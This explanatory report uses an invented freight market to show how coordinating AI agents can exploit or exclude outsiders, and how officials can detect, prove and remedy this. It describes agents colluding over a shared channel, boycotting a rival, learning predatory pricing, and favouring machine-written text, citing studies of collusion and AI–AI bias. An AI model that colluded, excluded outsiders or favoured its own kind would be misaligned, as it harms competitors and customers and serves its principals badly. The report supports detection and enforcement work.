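# When coordinating AI agents disadvantage outsiders: detecting, proving and prohibiting it

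## What it means for coordinating AI agents to disadvantage outsiders

AI agents are software systems that buy, sell, hire, bid, book and negotiate for a person or firm. They increasingly deal with other agents, and when they do, they can coordinate, meaning that they adjust their conduct to one another. Much of this coordination is useful, but it can disadvantage outsiders, the people and systems that take no part in it. Outsiders may pay more, wait longer, lose customers or get no reply. Competition officials, auditors, platform operators and judges then have to work out whether coordination caused the harm, whether it broke a law, and how to stop it.

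### Five carriers and a sixth

Suppose six carriers truck containers from a port to an inland city. Shippers post their loads online, carriers quote a price, and the shipper picks one. At five of the carriers, an AI agent quotes prices, assigns trucks and books pick-up times at the port terminal. The five agents share a channel where they can tell one another their quotes, truck locations and plans. At the sixth carrier, a human dispatcher does the same job by phone and computer, without access to the channel. The market is invented but plausible. *C.H. Robinson launches AI agents to reduce global freight delays* (The STAT Trade Times, 2026) reports that the logistics company C.H. Robinson now has agents in global freight that cut quoting times from days to minutes.

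Definitions of an AI agent vary, and the OECD compares them in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a workable one, which reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems and uses "principal" for whoever the agent acts for. Each of the five carriers is the principal of its agent. The five agents form a network, and whoever takes part in a network is an insider. An outsider is a person, firm or AI system that deals in the same setting but is not in the network. The sixth carrier and every shipper are outsiders. If the sixth carrier bought an AI agent, that agent would also be an outsider until it joined the channel.

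Messages are the plainest link between agents, as when one tells another that it will quote €1,200 for tomorrow's load. Agents are more loosely linked when they share a protocol, a set of formats and rules that lets them find one another, prove who they are and make deals. Two agents may use the same protocol without ever exchanging a message, but a carrier that cannot use it cannot take part at all. Hammond and colleagues expect agents to need such infrastructure, and think minimum standards for interoperability could be crucial to prevent users from being locked in.

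Agents may also have a common provider, a company that supplies or runs them and may see data from all its customers. This can link the agents even if the customers have no contact with each other. The best-known example is RealPage, which sold landlords software for setting rents. *AI agents are deciding who captures the value* (Candelon, Andres and Manchon, 2026) recounts that when the US Justice Department sued, it treated RealPage as a party to the coordination alongside the landlords. The settlement proposed in November 2025 bars RealPage from feeding its models competitors' current nonpublic data.

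Finally, agents can run on the same model. Two copies of one model, given similar instructions and the same load, will tend to quote similar prices. Hammond and colleagues note that decisions can become correlated through a common cause as well as through communication, so agents can act alike without exchanging messages. Investigators may be able to find message logs, or a provider's records of who supplied which data, but a shared model may leave little evidence except the pattern of conduct itself. Colville (2026) reports in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have all released personal agents since mid-2026, and fears that one or a few companies will come to dominate. If they do, strangers' agents will often share a provider, and perhaps a model, without anyone having arranged it.

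### Losing, exploitation and exclusion

Suppose the sixth carrier's profit halves in one quarter. The dispatcher knows that the five agents talk to one another and suspects them. The drop could have several quite different causes.

The agents might use the channel to swap return loads, so that trucks seldom drive back to the port empty after delivering inland. Their cost per haul falls from €1,000 to €850, they quote €950, and shippers take the cheaper offer. The dispatcher, whose hauls still cost €1,000, has lost to better competitors. Losing this way is not a wrong in itself, even when the winner is very powerful. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), which explain the EU's ban on abuse of market power, less efficient rivals may shrink or leave the market so long as the cause is competition on price, quality, choice or innovation.

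Or perhaps the dispatcher takes on more loads in busy weeks than she has trucks for, and hires trucks from the five to cover the rest. A hire used to cost her €1,000, but all five now charge €1,300 because their agents settled on that price over the channel. She pays it and keeps her customers, but loses her margin. This is exploitation, which means taking more from those one deals with without shutting anyone out. The agents would also exploit shippers if they raised their ordinary quotes together.

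A third possibility is that the agents book all the morning pick-up slots at the terminal, more than they need, and pass the spare ones to each other over the channel. The dispatcher's trucks get the remaining slots and arrive in the late afternoon, so shippers stop calling her, even though her trucks cost no more to run than anyone else's. This is exclusion, which covers any conduct that keeps an outsider from competing or taking part, or makes it costlier to do so. It can occur even if she stays in business. The European Commission counts driving a rival out as an exclusionary effect, but also raising barriers to entry, limiting a rival's growth and weakening the incentive to compete.

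We can distinguish these histories by asking what would solve the dispatcher's problem. If she has lost to better competitors, offering cheaper hauls would win back her loads. If the five are exploiting her, she needs someone else to hire from. If they are excluding her from the morning slots, she could still be left with afternoon slots even if she matched them on cost and service.

The categories overlap. The European Commission notes that the same conduct can both exploit and exclude, as it would here if the hire price rose so far that the dispatcher stopped accepting extra loads. The swap of return loads is also a harder case than it looks. If the five would let any carrier join, she has lost by staying out. If they refuse her, they still save money and shippers still benefit, but the refusal is part of the reason her costs are higher. Calling that "losing to better competitors" would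 assume what is in dispute.

### Why cooperation can have victims

Cooperation within a group can harm people outside it. Engineers generally want the agents they build to be good at cooperating, but the members of a cartel also cooperate. They share information, keep their promises and resist the temptation to undercut one another, which would be excellent teamwork if it did not make their customers pay higher prices.

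In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 paper promoting research on cooperation between AI systems, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues warned that better cooperation may harm those "excluded from the cooperating set". Their examples include reputation systems that help criminals trust each other, bidders who rig an auction, and groups that work together to transfer wealth to themselves rather than create it. Hammond and colleagues later listed collusion as one of three basic ways that multi-agent systems fail, using the word to mean cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

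Dafoe and colleagues nonetheless think that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate will usually do good on balance. They argue that cooperation by definition helps those who cooperate, while harm to others is a second-order effect. Gains in the ability to threaten and coerce tend to cancel out, as when two chess players both train harder. Larger cooperative groups also seem to have prevailed over small parasitic ones in both biological and human history.

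This is a reasonable case, but it depends heavily on the new ability being "widely shared". In the freight market only five of the six carriers have it, and the chess argument fails if only one side has trained. The hypothesis also concerns the net effect on everyone, so it could hold for freight as a whole, with cheaper hauls for thousands of shippers, even if the sixth carrier is worse off. Dafoe and colleagues themselves treat the conditions under which it holds as an open question.

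Some disadvantage arises without coordination. Hammond and colleagues describe an "agentic inequality" between people with strong agents and people with weak ones or none. A shipper who haggles with one very capable agent may do badly for that reason alone, and cutting off communication between the carriers would not help.

Not every harm to an outsider is collusion. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) gives the usual definition, in which several parties together depart from the rules that bind them in order to gain an advantage at the expense of others. Swapping return loads takes business from the sixth carrier but may not break any rule, while agreeing to charge her €1,300 both harms her and breaks a rule.

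Insiders who raise prices together also gain a motive to exclude outsiders who could undercut them. Suppose the five agents quote shippers €1,300 for a haul that costs €1,000. The dispatcher benefits at first, because she can quote €1,200 and fill every truck she owns. But if she can buy more trucks, she will keep taking loads until the five have to cut their price. According to the European Commission, coordination succeeds only where pressure from competitors and customers is too weak to undo it. Idowu and colleagues describe a real case in France's mobile market. Before 2012, the three established operators had together avoided offering low-cost options. Then a fourth, Free Mobile, entered, and each of the three launched a low-cost brand to protect its market share. An investigator who finds that a network has raised its prices therefore has good reason to look at how it treats anyone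 who could undercut it.

### Agreement and power

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust, mostly deals with two kinds of conduct. In the first, firms that should have been competing make an agreement that restricts competition. In the second, a firm with great power over a market abuses that power. The FTC, one of the two US federal agencies that enforce antitrust law, similarly divides anticompetitive practices into agreements between competitors and monopolization by a single firm.

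In the United States, the two questions correspond to the first two sections of the Sherman Act. The Congressional Research Service's *Antitrust Law* explains that Section 1 prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. A few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing between competitors with no joint production, are illegal in themselves. For most others, courts consider the parties' market power and the agreement's effect on competition. Section 2 prohibits monopolization and attempts to monopolize. Similarly, Article 101 of the EU treaty covers agreements and Article 102 covers abuse of dominance. Dominance is market power that lets a firm act largely independently of its competitors and customers. The European Commission's *Application of Article 102 TFEU* records that the Commission adopted its first guidelines on exclusion under Article 102 in September 2026 and withdrew its 2009 guidance.

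Dominance is not unlawful in itself, but it brings a special responsibility, so a dominant firm may have to refrain from things its smaller rivals are free to do.

The freight market example would be easy to classify legally if human managers had made the decisions. If the heads of the five carriers had met and agreed to keep the morning slots from the sixth, a court would look for evidence of an agreement, and lawyers might call this a group boycott. If one carrier owned the terminal and gave its own trucks the best slots, the issue would be that carrier's power and whether it had unlawfully favored itself.

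Now suppose that the five carriers never met. Each told its agent to keep the trucks full and the margins healthy, and the agents came to hold slots for one another over a channel that no manager reads. It is unclear whether the carriers agreed to anything. Lawyers and economists have long distinguished explicit collusion, in which the parties communicate, from tacit collusion, in which they only watch and respond to each other. Hammond and colleagues doubt that this distinction will work for agents whose communication can look very different from ours, and add that it is hard to ascribe intent to the simpler systems. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI and consumer markets*, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has raised the risk of agents colluding even without explicit agreement among the humans behind them. The same difficulty arises inside a company. Candelon,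 Andres and Manchon call it "functional innocence", in which responsibility disappears along a chain of individually defensible decisions and everyone can say in good faith that they decided nothing.

It may be easier to decide whose act it was. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says that businesses are responsible if an agent they use does something illegal. In August 2026 a US appeals court, in a dispute over whether Perplexity's shopping agent may enter Amazon's store, reasoned that the user is the one who gains access, because the agent acts only when its user tells it to. Neither statement is about competition law, but both suggest that the act is the principal's. Even if each of the five carriers were fully responsible for what its own agent did, a court would still have to decide the harder question of whether the five acts amount to an agreement.

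The question about power is difficult for a different reason. Perhaps none of the five carriers is large enough to count as dominant, and the company that supplies their agents hauls no freight. EU law partly answers this with collective dominance, in which several independent firms together hold the power that one dominant firm would have. The European Commission accepts that this can arise from tacit coordination without an agreement. Enforcement on that basis has been rare, though the Commission expects that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance. Abuse under Article 102 is also an objective concept, so an authority generally need not prove that anyone intended to distort competition, which helps when nobody can say what an agent intended.

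Other difficulties affect both questions. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer can copy or slightly alter an agent at almost no cost, so it is unclear whether a penalty on the old version applies to the new one. They add that nobody has a reliable way to distinguish harmful collusion from cooperation that benefits everyone. In *Artificial intelligence and competitive dynamics in downstream markets*, written for the OECD, Thiemann (2025) lists the attribution of liability and the implications of agentic AI among the subjects that still need research.

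### The order of work

An official who receives the dispatcher's complaint should first work out how five agents could keep a sixth carrier from loads, slots or customers. The answer determines which records to ask for. The evidence then has to show how much worse outsiders fare and how readily agents of this sort coordinate. The official also has to establish the cause, because the dispatcher may simply have lost to cheaper trucks, or the agents may run on a model that treats its own kind better even without coordination, a tendency known as favouritism. The legal question comes later, because a court can sensibly decide whether there was an unlawful agreement or an abuse of power only once the official knows what the agents did, and to whom. The remedy comes last because it has to fit the cause. Closing the channel between the five agents will do little for the dispatcher if they would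 make the same choices without it.

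## Identify how the group shuts the outsider out

The sixth carrier's dispatcher can show an official that she is losing loads, but she usually cannot see what the five agents did to cause it. They may have refused to trade with her, arranged for her suppliers to charge her more, undercut her prices to the few shippers she needed to keep, or changed their software so that hers no longer connects. These methods leave evidence in different places, and some of the most useful records belong to companies outside the network.

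### Refusal and worse terms

A plain refusal is the easiest method to find. Suppose the dispatcher has bought return loads from the five carriers for years and then, starting on March 1, all five agents decline or ignore her requests. The official needs the date the refusals began, the requests, and a list of the loads the five had available that day. If some of those loads were never carried, or went to another insider for less than she had offered, a shortage cannot explain the refusal.

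A group can also shut an outsider out by penalizing customers who deal with it. *Parallel Exclusion* (Hemphill and Wu, 2013) describes eight shipping lines that carried goods between Europe and West and Central Africa. Between Zaire and northern Europe, the lines gave a 12.5% discount to customers who shipped only with them. They blacklisted customers who made even slight use of an independent line, and those customers lost both the discount and any expectation of "normal adequate service". An independent line might have noticed only that it was losing customers. An investigator had to read the customers' contracts to learn why.

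A firm can weaken its competitors by making their inputs, customers or access more expensive, a general strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. *Anticompetitive Exclusion* (Krattenmaker and Salop, 1986) describes four ways to do this through deals with suppliers. The paper leaves aside agreements made only among competitors, but a network of carriers that buys things together can use the same methods.

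The group can tie up the cheapest source of something its rivals need, which Krattenmaker and Salop call a bottleneck. A group of American railroads once controlled the only rail bridges over the Mississippi at St. Louis, and could give other railroads worse terms for crossing. The five carriers would have a bottleneck if they held all the morning slots at the port terminal. Where no single source is best, the group can instead take so much of the ordinary supply that the rest becomes more expensive. The telltale sign is that the group buys supply it doesn't use. In the early 1930s, according to the US Justice Department, the three big cigarette makers bought up the cheap tobacco leaf that discount brands depended on, and Hemphill and Wu note that there was no evidence they ever used it. To check for this in the freight market, the official would compare the slots the five carriers booked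 with the trucks that turned up.

The other two methods stop suppliers from competing with one another. A group acts as "cartel ringmaster" when it persuades several suppliers to charge the outsider more. The official would then see unrelated suppliers raise their prices at about the same time, but only for the dispatcher. The "Frankenstein monster" is harder to trace. If the five sign exclusive contracts with all but one of the companies that lease trailers, the last company can charge the dispatcher a monopoly price. That company has no deal with the network and may never have exchanged a message with it, so the network's logs would show nothing about the price rise.

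Exclusive contracts do not always raise anyone's costs. When the five sign an exclusive contract with one trailer company, they take its trailers off the market, but they also stop renting from the other companies, whose trailers become available to the dispatcher, so her rent may not change. Krattenmaker and Salop criticised American courts for overlooking this and treating the loss of a supplier as harm in itself. They would ask first whether rivals' costs rose significantly, and then whether the rise let the excluding firm raise its own price. Doubling the price of a $1 input hardly matters to a firm whose other inputs cost $1,000. Even a serious rise in one rival's costs gives the group no power over price if other carriers are able and willing to make up for that rival's lost output. Shippers are then no worse off, although the dispatcher may be.

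### What refusal earns, and what could break it

In a simpler version of the freight example, shippers post 1,000 loads a month and each haul costs any carrier €80. If the five ask for more than €80, shippers go to the sixth carrier, so the price stays at €80 and no carrier profits on these loads. The five also earn €3,000 a month, or €600 each, by selling return loads to the sixth carrier. The sixth carrier needs return loads even when it wins none of the 1,000, because some of its trucks work for regular customers elsewhere.

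Now the five stop selling. The sixth carrier's trucks drive back empty and its cost rises to €92 a load. The five can charge just under €92 without losing a shipper, which brings in about an extra €12,000 a month, or €2,400 each. After forgoing €3,000 in fees, they are €9,000 ahead together. Suppose also that each of the five has trucks for only 200 loads a month, so none can gain by undercutting the other four.

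An insider could still cheat by secretly supplying the sixth carrier. If carriers set their quotes once a month, that insider keeps its €2,400 for the month and collects all €3,000 in fees, for a total of €5,400. The next month the sixth carrier, whose cost is back at €80, quotes €80. The margin is gone, so the others have no reason to keep refusing, and each insider earns €600 in fees as before.

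Whether cheating pays depends on how much an insider cares about later months. Let d be the value it puts on a euro next month compared with a euro today, allowing for the chance that the arrangement ends anyway. Refusing for good is worth 2,400/(1 − d). Cheating is worth 5,400 now plus 600 a month from then on, so refusal holds if

2,400/(1 − d) ≥ 5,400 + 600d/(1 − d).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) gives 2,400 ≥ 5,400 − 4,800d, and therefore d ≥ 0.625.

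This threshold is low. A firm that discounts the future at 10% a year has a monthly d of about 0.99, so impatience alone will seldom end the refusal. The refusal might end if there is a real chance that the market will soon change, or if a member can cheat without being detected.

The figure of 0.625 applies to a period as long as the other four take to notice cheating and respond. If they need three months, an insider has to value next month's income at about 0.85 of this month's. If they need a week, 0.13 is enough. If they need a day, the cheat gains about €100 in extra fees and then loses €1,800 a month. Cheng and Nowag (2023) observe in *Algorithmic Predation and Exclusion* that algorithms can watch thousands of prices at once and respond to a defecting rival almost instantly. The five agents also share truck locations and plans, so a return load that no insider's truck carried would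 stand out within hours. An official should therefore look for signs that the insiders police each other, as well as for the refusal itself. Such signs include messages in which an agent asks who supplied the sixth carrier, or an insider that suddenly stops receiving loads from the others.

Larger groups are also harder to hold together. If n insiders split the same totals, the condition becomes d ≥ n/(n + 3), which is 0.4 for two insiders, 0.625 for five and 0.87 for twenty. A cheat takes all the fees but bears only its own share of the lost margin, and that share shrinks as the group grows. Hemphill and Wu find the same pattern in history. In the 1930s an American guild of 176 dress manufacturers boycotted shops that sold cheap copies of its members' designs. It monitored some 12,000 shops and sent its members a monthly list of offenders. After the Supreme Court condemned the arrangement,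 the guild urged its members to continue the boycott individually, and it collapsed. A network of agents could do that policing with very little effort, so the small groups of the past may be a poor guide to how large an excluding group can become.

### Why exclusion can outlast a price agreement

Hemphill and Wu argue that parallel exclusion, in which several firms each act to block or slow an entrant, tends to be more stable than parallel pricing. Firms that want to keep prices up have to settle on one price, revise it whenever costs or demand change, and divide the gains. Exclusion is often just a choice of whether to deal with the entrant. Firms can also check each other's compliance more easily, because a contract with an entrant is harder to hide than a discount to one customer. Finally, firms can end a price war and return to the old price, but once an entrant has customers who rely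 on it, the market has changed permanently.

Their main example is credit cards. In 1991 Visa barred its member banks from issuing American Express cards. MasterCard could have kept allowing them and won over banks that wanted to issue both, as some of its managers argued, but it adopted the same rule a few years later. Hemphill and Wu think the exclusion held because the rule was simple and visible, but they acknowledge another explanation. Largely the same banks owned Visa and MasterCard, so MasterCard had less to gain by taking business from Visa. This makes the case weaker evidence for their theory. It may be a closer parallel to agents that share a provider, since the provider also has little interest in whether one customer beats another.

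The freight numbers support part of the argument. If each of the five had enough trucks to carry all 1,000 loads, an insider could lower its quote slightly, take the whole market for a month and earn nearly €12,000 instead of €2,400. By the same calculation as before, the high price would survive only if d were at least 0.84, so an insider would have a much stronger incentive to cheat on price than on the refusal.

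But Hemphill and Wu go further and predict that firms that compete on price may still cooperate on exclusion. That would make no sense in this example, because if the five competed the price back down to €80, they would be giving up €3,000 a month in fees for nothing. The prediction makes sense only if exclusion benefits the firms in some other way, most likely by protecting them from a newcomer whose product could wipe them out. Firms facing that threat may exclude the newcomer just to keep earning small profits.

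In some markets, each firm does best by excluding a newcomer, whatever the other firms do. Suppose each of the five carriers served a different inland city, and the sixth wanted to enter all of them. A carrier that let it in would lose business in its own city and win none from the other four. Each would therefore keep it out even if the rest welcomed it, and each refusal would make it harder for the newcomer to reach an efficient size. Hemphill and Wu see this in the regional telephone companies created by the 1984 breakup of AT&T, none of which needed encouragement from the others to keep competitors out. A 1996 law required these companies to lease lines to new competitors, who accused one company after another of delay and even sabotage.

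An official who finds that five agents refused the same outsider, but finds no messages about it, cannot tell from this alone whether they coordinated. They may have worked together to exclude the outsider without exchanging messages, or each may have had sufficient reason to refuse on its own.

Firms can also coordinate by continuing past practices instead of communicating. After a court broke up the American tobacco monopoly in 1911, its successors kept several of the old practices, including exclusive dealing with a favoured distributor. Hemphill and Wu suggest that firms often exclude by following custom, without making a new plan. AI agents could exclude outsiders in the same way if, for example, a carrier loads a list of approved trading partners into its new agent, so it is worth asking where the agent's settings came from.

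This stability has limits, because a strong outsider can play one incumbent off against another, especially by offering the first to defect something the rest will not get. When Google released its Android phone software in 2007, the four main US wireless carriers had reason to keep it out because it made free internet calls easier. T-Mobile, the weakest of them, announced that it would use Android, and the others eventually followed. A large shipper might help the dispatcher in a similar way by promising its business to the first carrier to sell her return loads.

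### Closing a protocol, and when that is efficient

A network can also shut an outsider out by changing the rules for taking part. Hemphill and Wu describe how American makers of steel conduit, the piping that holds electrical wires, blocked a plastic rival that was cheaper, lighter and easier to cut. Plastic conduit needed approval in the national electrical code, which depended on a vote at a fire-safety association's annual meeting. The steel makers signed up 230 new members to vote against it, including the wife of one company's sales director, and the proposal failed. The scheme was cheap because it required no payments to suppliers or distributors. By Hemphill and Wu's reasoning, cheap methods should be the most common, since they can be profitable even when the incumbents earn little.

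Among AI agents, the equivalent might be a new version of the protocol that accepts only agents with a certificate from the insiders' provider. Or the network might cut the dispatcher off from a shared feed of cancelled terminal slots, so that she hears of openings only after the five have filled them. Technical signs include rejected connections, a changed specification, and messages that arrive late or incomplete. The official should ask what the new requirement does. If it stops impostors, there should be some record of impostors, or at least of somebody worrying about them. It also matters whether the outsider has an alternative. Krattenmaker and Salop raise this issue about the Associated Press, whose members could keep its news from their competitors. The excluded newspapers were free to form their own association, and the Supreme Court never explained why that was not enough. A rival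 protocol would do little for the dispatcher if nobody with return loads used it.

Hemphill and Wu accept that some exclusion is efficient. Every standard excludes products that do not comply with it, but a standard such as Wi-Fi also makes entry easier, because a firm can make one compatible device without building the whole system. They also defend contracts under which American petrol stations bought fuel from a single oil company. The oil company had paid for pumps and signs, and its reputation could have suffered if a station sold another firm's fuel under the oil company's name. The contracts made it somewhat harder for a new refiner to find outlets, but Hemphill and Wu think the benefits probably outweighed that.

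These concessions limit what the stability argument can prove. A simple rule, visible compliance and lasting effects can help both a harmful boycott and a good technical standard survive. If all five carriers have refused the dispatcher for three years, an official cannot tell from that alone whether they are maintaining a harmful boycott or following a good standard. The theory explains how exclusion can last without an agreement, but not whether the exclusion harmed anyone.

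In the freight example, one way to tell why the five refuse the dispatcher is to compare the fees they lose with the costs they avoid. Refusing her loses them €3,000 a month in fees. Suppose she confirms bookings by phone an hour late, and the waiting costs them €4,000. Then they would refuse her even if the price stayed at €80. But if the waiting costs them only €500, the refusal makes sense only because it lets them charge more. An official can estimate both figures from records kept when the five still traded with her.

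### Undercutting only the customers who might leave

The methods so far raise the outsider's costs or worsen its access. A group can also drive the outsider out with low prices. In the classic form, predatory pricing, a firm charges less than its costs until its rivals give up, then raises its price to recover the losses. This is expensive for the predator because it normally has to offer the low price to every customer, including those who would have stayed anyway.

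Cheng and Nowag argue that algorithms could remove much of that burden by identifying the customers who are likely to switch, so that the firm can offer the low price only to them. If the five carriers cut their quote from €80 to €70 for all 1,000 loads, they lose €10,000 a month. If the sixth carrier depends on shippers who post 150 of those loads, the five can cut the price for those shippers alone and lose €1,500 a month. Over six months, the blanket cut costs €60,000 and the targeted one €9,000. If the sixth carrier then leaves and the price rises to €92, the five recover €60,000 in five months, or €9,000 in about three weeks.

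This would barely show in market averages, since the average price falls only from €80 to €78.50. The official needs individual quotes, matched to the shippers who received them, to see whether shippers who have recently asked the sixth carrier for a price get low quotes while similar shippers who have not asked get ordinary ones.

Cheng and Nowag's closest real case concerns drivers, not customers. Uber ran a program called "Hell" that collected data on which drivers were available through a competitor's app and compared it with Uber's own records. Over time, this identified the drivers who worked for both. Uber then sent them more rides and paid them bonuses for reaching a weekly target, without telling them why. The competitor could not easily do the same because it did not know which drivers Uber was targeting, so it would have had to pay all of its drivers more.

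Cheng and Nowag acknowledge that much of their argument concerns future developments. Finding out that a driver works for two apps is far easier than working out what a customer would pay, and they describe truly personal prices as more a theoretical possibility than a reality. Their argument needs only a cruder sorting of customers, which they consider attainable if it does not exist already. They also note that an entrant with enough data could target the dominant firm's customers in return. The channel therefore matters in the freight market, because five agents that pool their quote requests can see which shippers are shopping around, while the dispatcher knows only about those who called her.

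Unlike Uber, a group has to decide who bears the losses, and every insider would like the others to make the low quotes. Hemphill and Wu think joint predatory pricing is much harder to coordinate than joint exclusion for this sort of reason. Agents with a shared channel could take turns or compensate one another, but that would leave a record, and a rota for loss-making quotes would be very hard to explain innocently.

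### Learned predation, and why sceptics doubt it

Pricing agents might also learn predation without anyone telling them to. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) tested this with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error which actions earn the most. Three simulated firms sold the same good over four rounds. A firm that charged less than the average gained customers for the next round, but only gradually, as when people are slow to switch. A firm whose demand fell too low to cover its unit cost left the market permanently, and the remaining firms took over its customers.

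Two of the firms always had a unit cost of 0.8. The researchers varied the third firm's cost in 60 steps from 0.42 to 0.95, and tried two learning algorithms, with and without knowledge of each firm's demand. They ran each combination five times, for 1,200 training runs in all. They then searched for better strategies and found none that would have added more than 0.032 to a firm's total profit. When the third firm's cost was low, its possible gain was at most about 5% of what it could have earned. The agents had therefore come close to an equilibrium, in which each does as well as it can given what the others do.

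Predation appeared when costs differed enough. With a very large cost advantage, the third firm drove out both rivals. With a somewhat smaller advantage, it drove out one rival and shared the market with the other. At a cost of 0.51, for instance, it began by pricing close to its own cost. One rival was gone by the third round, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. When costs were more nearly equal, all three firms stayed. When the third firm's costs were well above the others', the other two drove it out, although they could not communicate. What the firms could observe about demand made no significant difference.

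This last pattern resembles the freight market after the refusal, where a group of low-cost carriers faces one whose costs have risen. It suggests that the methods could work together. The five could first raise the sixth carrier's costs, and their pricing agents could then find it profitable to drive that carrier out. Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler did not test that sequence. Their model takes the cost differences as given, so the firm that leaves is usually the less efficient one. Consumers sometimes gained overall, because the early price cuts saved them more than the later increases cost them. But with only four rounds, the survivors had little time to charge high prices, and a market that lasts for years could leave buyers worse off.

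The simulated firms never sold at a loss, because they could not price below their own cost in the model. They gave up profit they could have made in a market without exits. Calling this predation uses a broader definition than the classic one, which involves selling at a loss.

In *Predatory Pricing Algorithms*, Leslie (2023) answers the three main reasons sceptics have long given for thinking that predatory pricing seldom pays. The first is that the predator loses more than its victim because it sells more at the low price. Leslie replies that targeted discounts shrink the losses. The second is that the predator's threat to keep prices low is hard to believe, because everyone knows it would rather stop losing money. He replies that an algorithm can commit to a price war in a way a human manager cannot. The third is that the rivals it drove out will come back once it raises its price. He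 replies that algorithms offer new ways to recover the money, such as locking customers in.

The reply about losses is the strongest of the three, and the freight numbers support it. The reply about commitment is less certain, because an owner who can program an agent to fight can usually reprogram it to stop. The simulation didn't test whether rivals would return, because its firms were unable to. The sceptics' objections also don't apply to the other methods of exclusion. Krattenmaker and Salop considered raising rivals' costs a more credible strategy than predatory pricing because it need not involve a loss, even at the start. The five carriers profit from refusing return loads in the first month, whereas undercutting pays only if the sixth carrier leaves and stays away. Before building a case on low quotes, an official should therefore find out how quickly a carrier could lease trucks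 and start again, and whether shippers' own agents would still ask it for a price.

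## Rule out favouritism that needs no coordination

Shippers' agents may stop choosing the sixth carrier without anyone telling them to and without exchanging messages, if they favour text written by other AI models. Suppose a shipper's agent compares six offers for a load. Five come from the other carriers' agents, in polished paragraphs that repeat the wording of the shipper's request. The sixth comes from the dispatcher and reads "can do Tues, 1150, call me". If the shipper's agent prefers machine-written text, the dispatcher will lose loads she should have won.

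An official should check for favouritism early because it can produce the same complaint as a boycott. The check is also fairly easy, since it needs a copy of the model but no message logs. The official can seldom rule out favouritism entirely, so it is more useful to ask how much of the dispatcher's loss favouritism could explain.

### Agents that prefer machine-written offers

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested a choice similar to the shipper's. They asked five language models to choose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products from an online shop, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. Some models tend to pick whichever description comes first, so the researchers showed every pair in both orders. They also gave pairs to 13 research assistants, who did not know which description a model had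 written.

The table gives the percentage of choices that went to the machine-written version.

| Item | Written by GPT-4: models' choices | Written by GPT-4: people's choices | Written by GPT-3.5: models' choices | Written by GPT-3.5: people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 89 | 36 | 66 | 29 |
| Papers | 78 | 61 | 60 | 49 |
| Films | 70 | 58 | 56 | 57 |

The gap between models and people is very large for products, modest for papers, and absent for films when GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries. The human figures are rough because only about six people judged each kind of item. These people could also say they had no preference, whereas the models had to recommend something. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the three open-weight models in the study are several generations behind those companies use in late 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a shipper's agent would do today.

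The models may have preferred the machine-written text because it was better. Yu (2025) suggested in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal that published the study, that the human texts may have been less polished even where their substance was the same. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that online sellers often hire professionals to describe their products and that academics work hard on their abstracts. They added that they count as bias only the amount by which the models' preference exceeds people's.

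Yu's explanation may account for part of the results on papers and films, where people also leaned towards GPT-4's text. It explains the product results much less well, because people chose the machine's version only about a third of the time. A product description that persuades software but puts off buyers isn't better for a shop. An official can leave this dispute open at first, because under either explanation the dispatcher loses loads without any coordination. The dispute matters later, when someone has to decide whether she lost because other offers were clearer or because an agent served its shipper badly.

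It also matters whether each model prefers its own writing or all models prefer the same writing. The dispatcher could have any model write her offers if they all prefer the same writing, but she would need to know which model each shipper uses if each prefers its own. Żatuchin (2026) tested this in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, using the original data, in which each of five models had judged texts by all five. Models chose their own text 1.9 percentage points more often than they chose another model's, a difference small enough to be chance. The test would almost certainly have detected a difference of five points. Each of the five models, however, chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and he discloses that the answer bears on his business, but anyone can recompute his figures from public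 data.

Other experiments do find that some models favour their own text, but not consistently. According to Żatuchin's survey of this research, Yang and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of texts of equal quality. Eight favoured their own text, and nine marked it down. Several teams also found that models favour text from other models of the same family, usually by 3 to 12 points.

### Favouritism in hiring

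Researchers have studied favouritism most closely in hiring, where applicants use models to write résumés and employers use models to screen them. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 human-written résumés from before such tools were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had a model write a new one from the rest. They then asked the same model to pick the stronger of the two summaries.

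After adjusting for features of the text such as length, tone and vocabulary, Xu and colleagues found that the larger models preferred their own summaries to human ones by 67 to 82 percentage points. This is the chance of choosing the model's own summary minus the chance of choosing the human one, so a preference of 82 points means that the model would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

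The adjustments can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to judge some of the pairs. Three models chose their own summaries even when people thought the human version was better. This is stronger evidence against the "simply better" explanation than the statistical adjustment, although only three people judged each type of comparison. Models' preference for their own summaries over another model's was weaker and varied a lot. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries, while GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own.

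Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool held two résumés for each of five candidates, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the screening model, and the model shortlisted four of the ten. Résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, with the largest advantage in fields such as sales and accounting. The pools were artificial because real employers don't receive two versions of each candidate's résumé, and a screener comparing many near-identical résumés has little except style to distinguish them.

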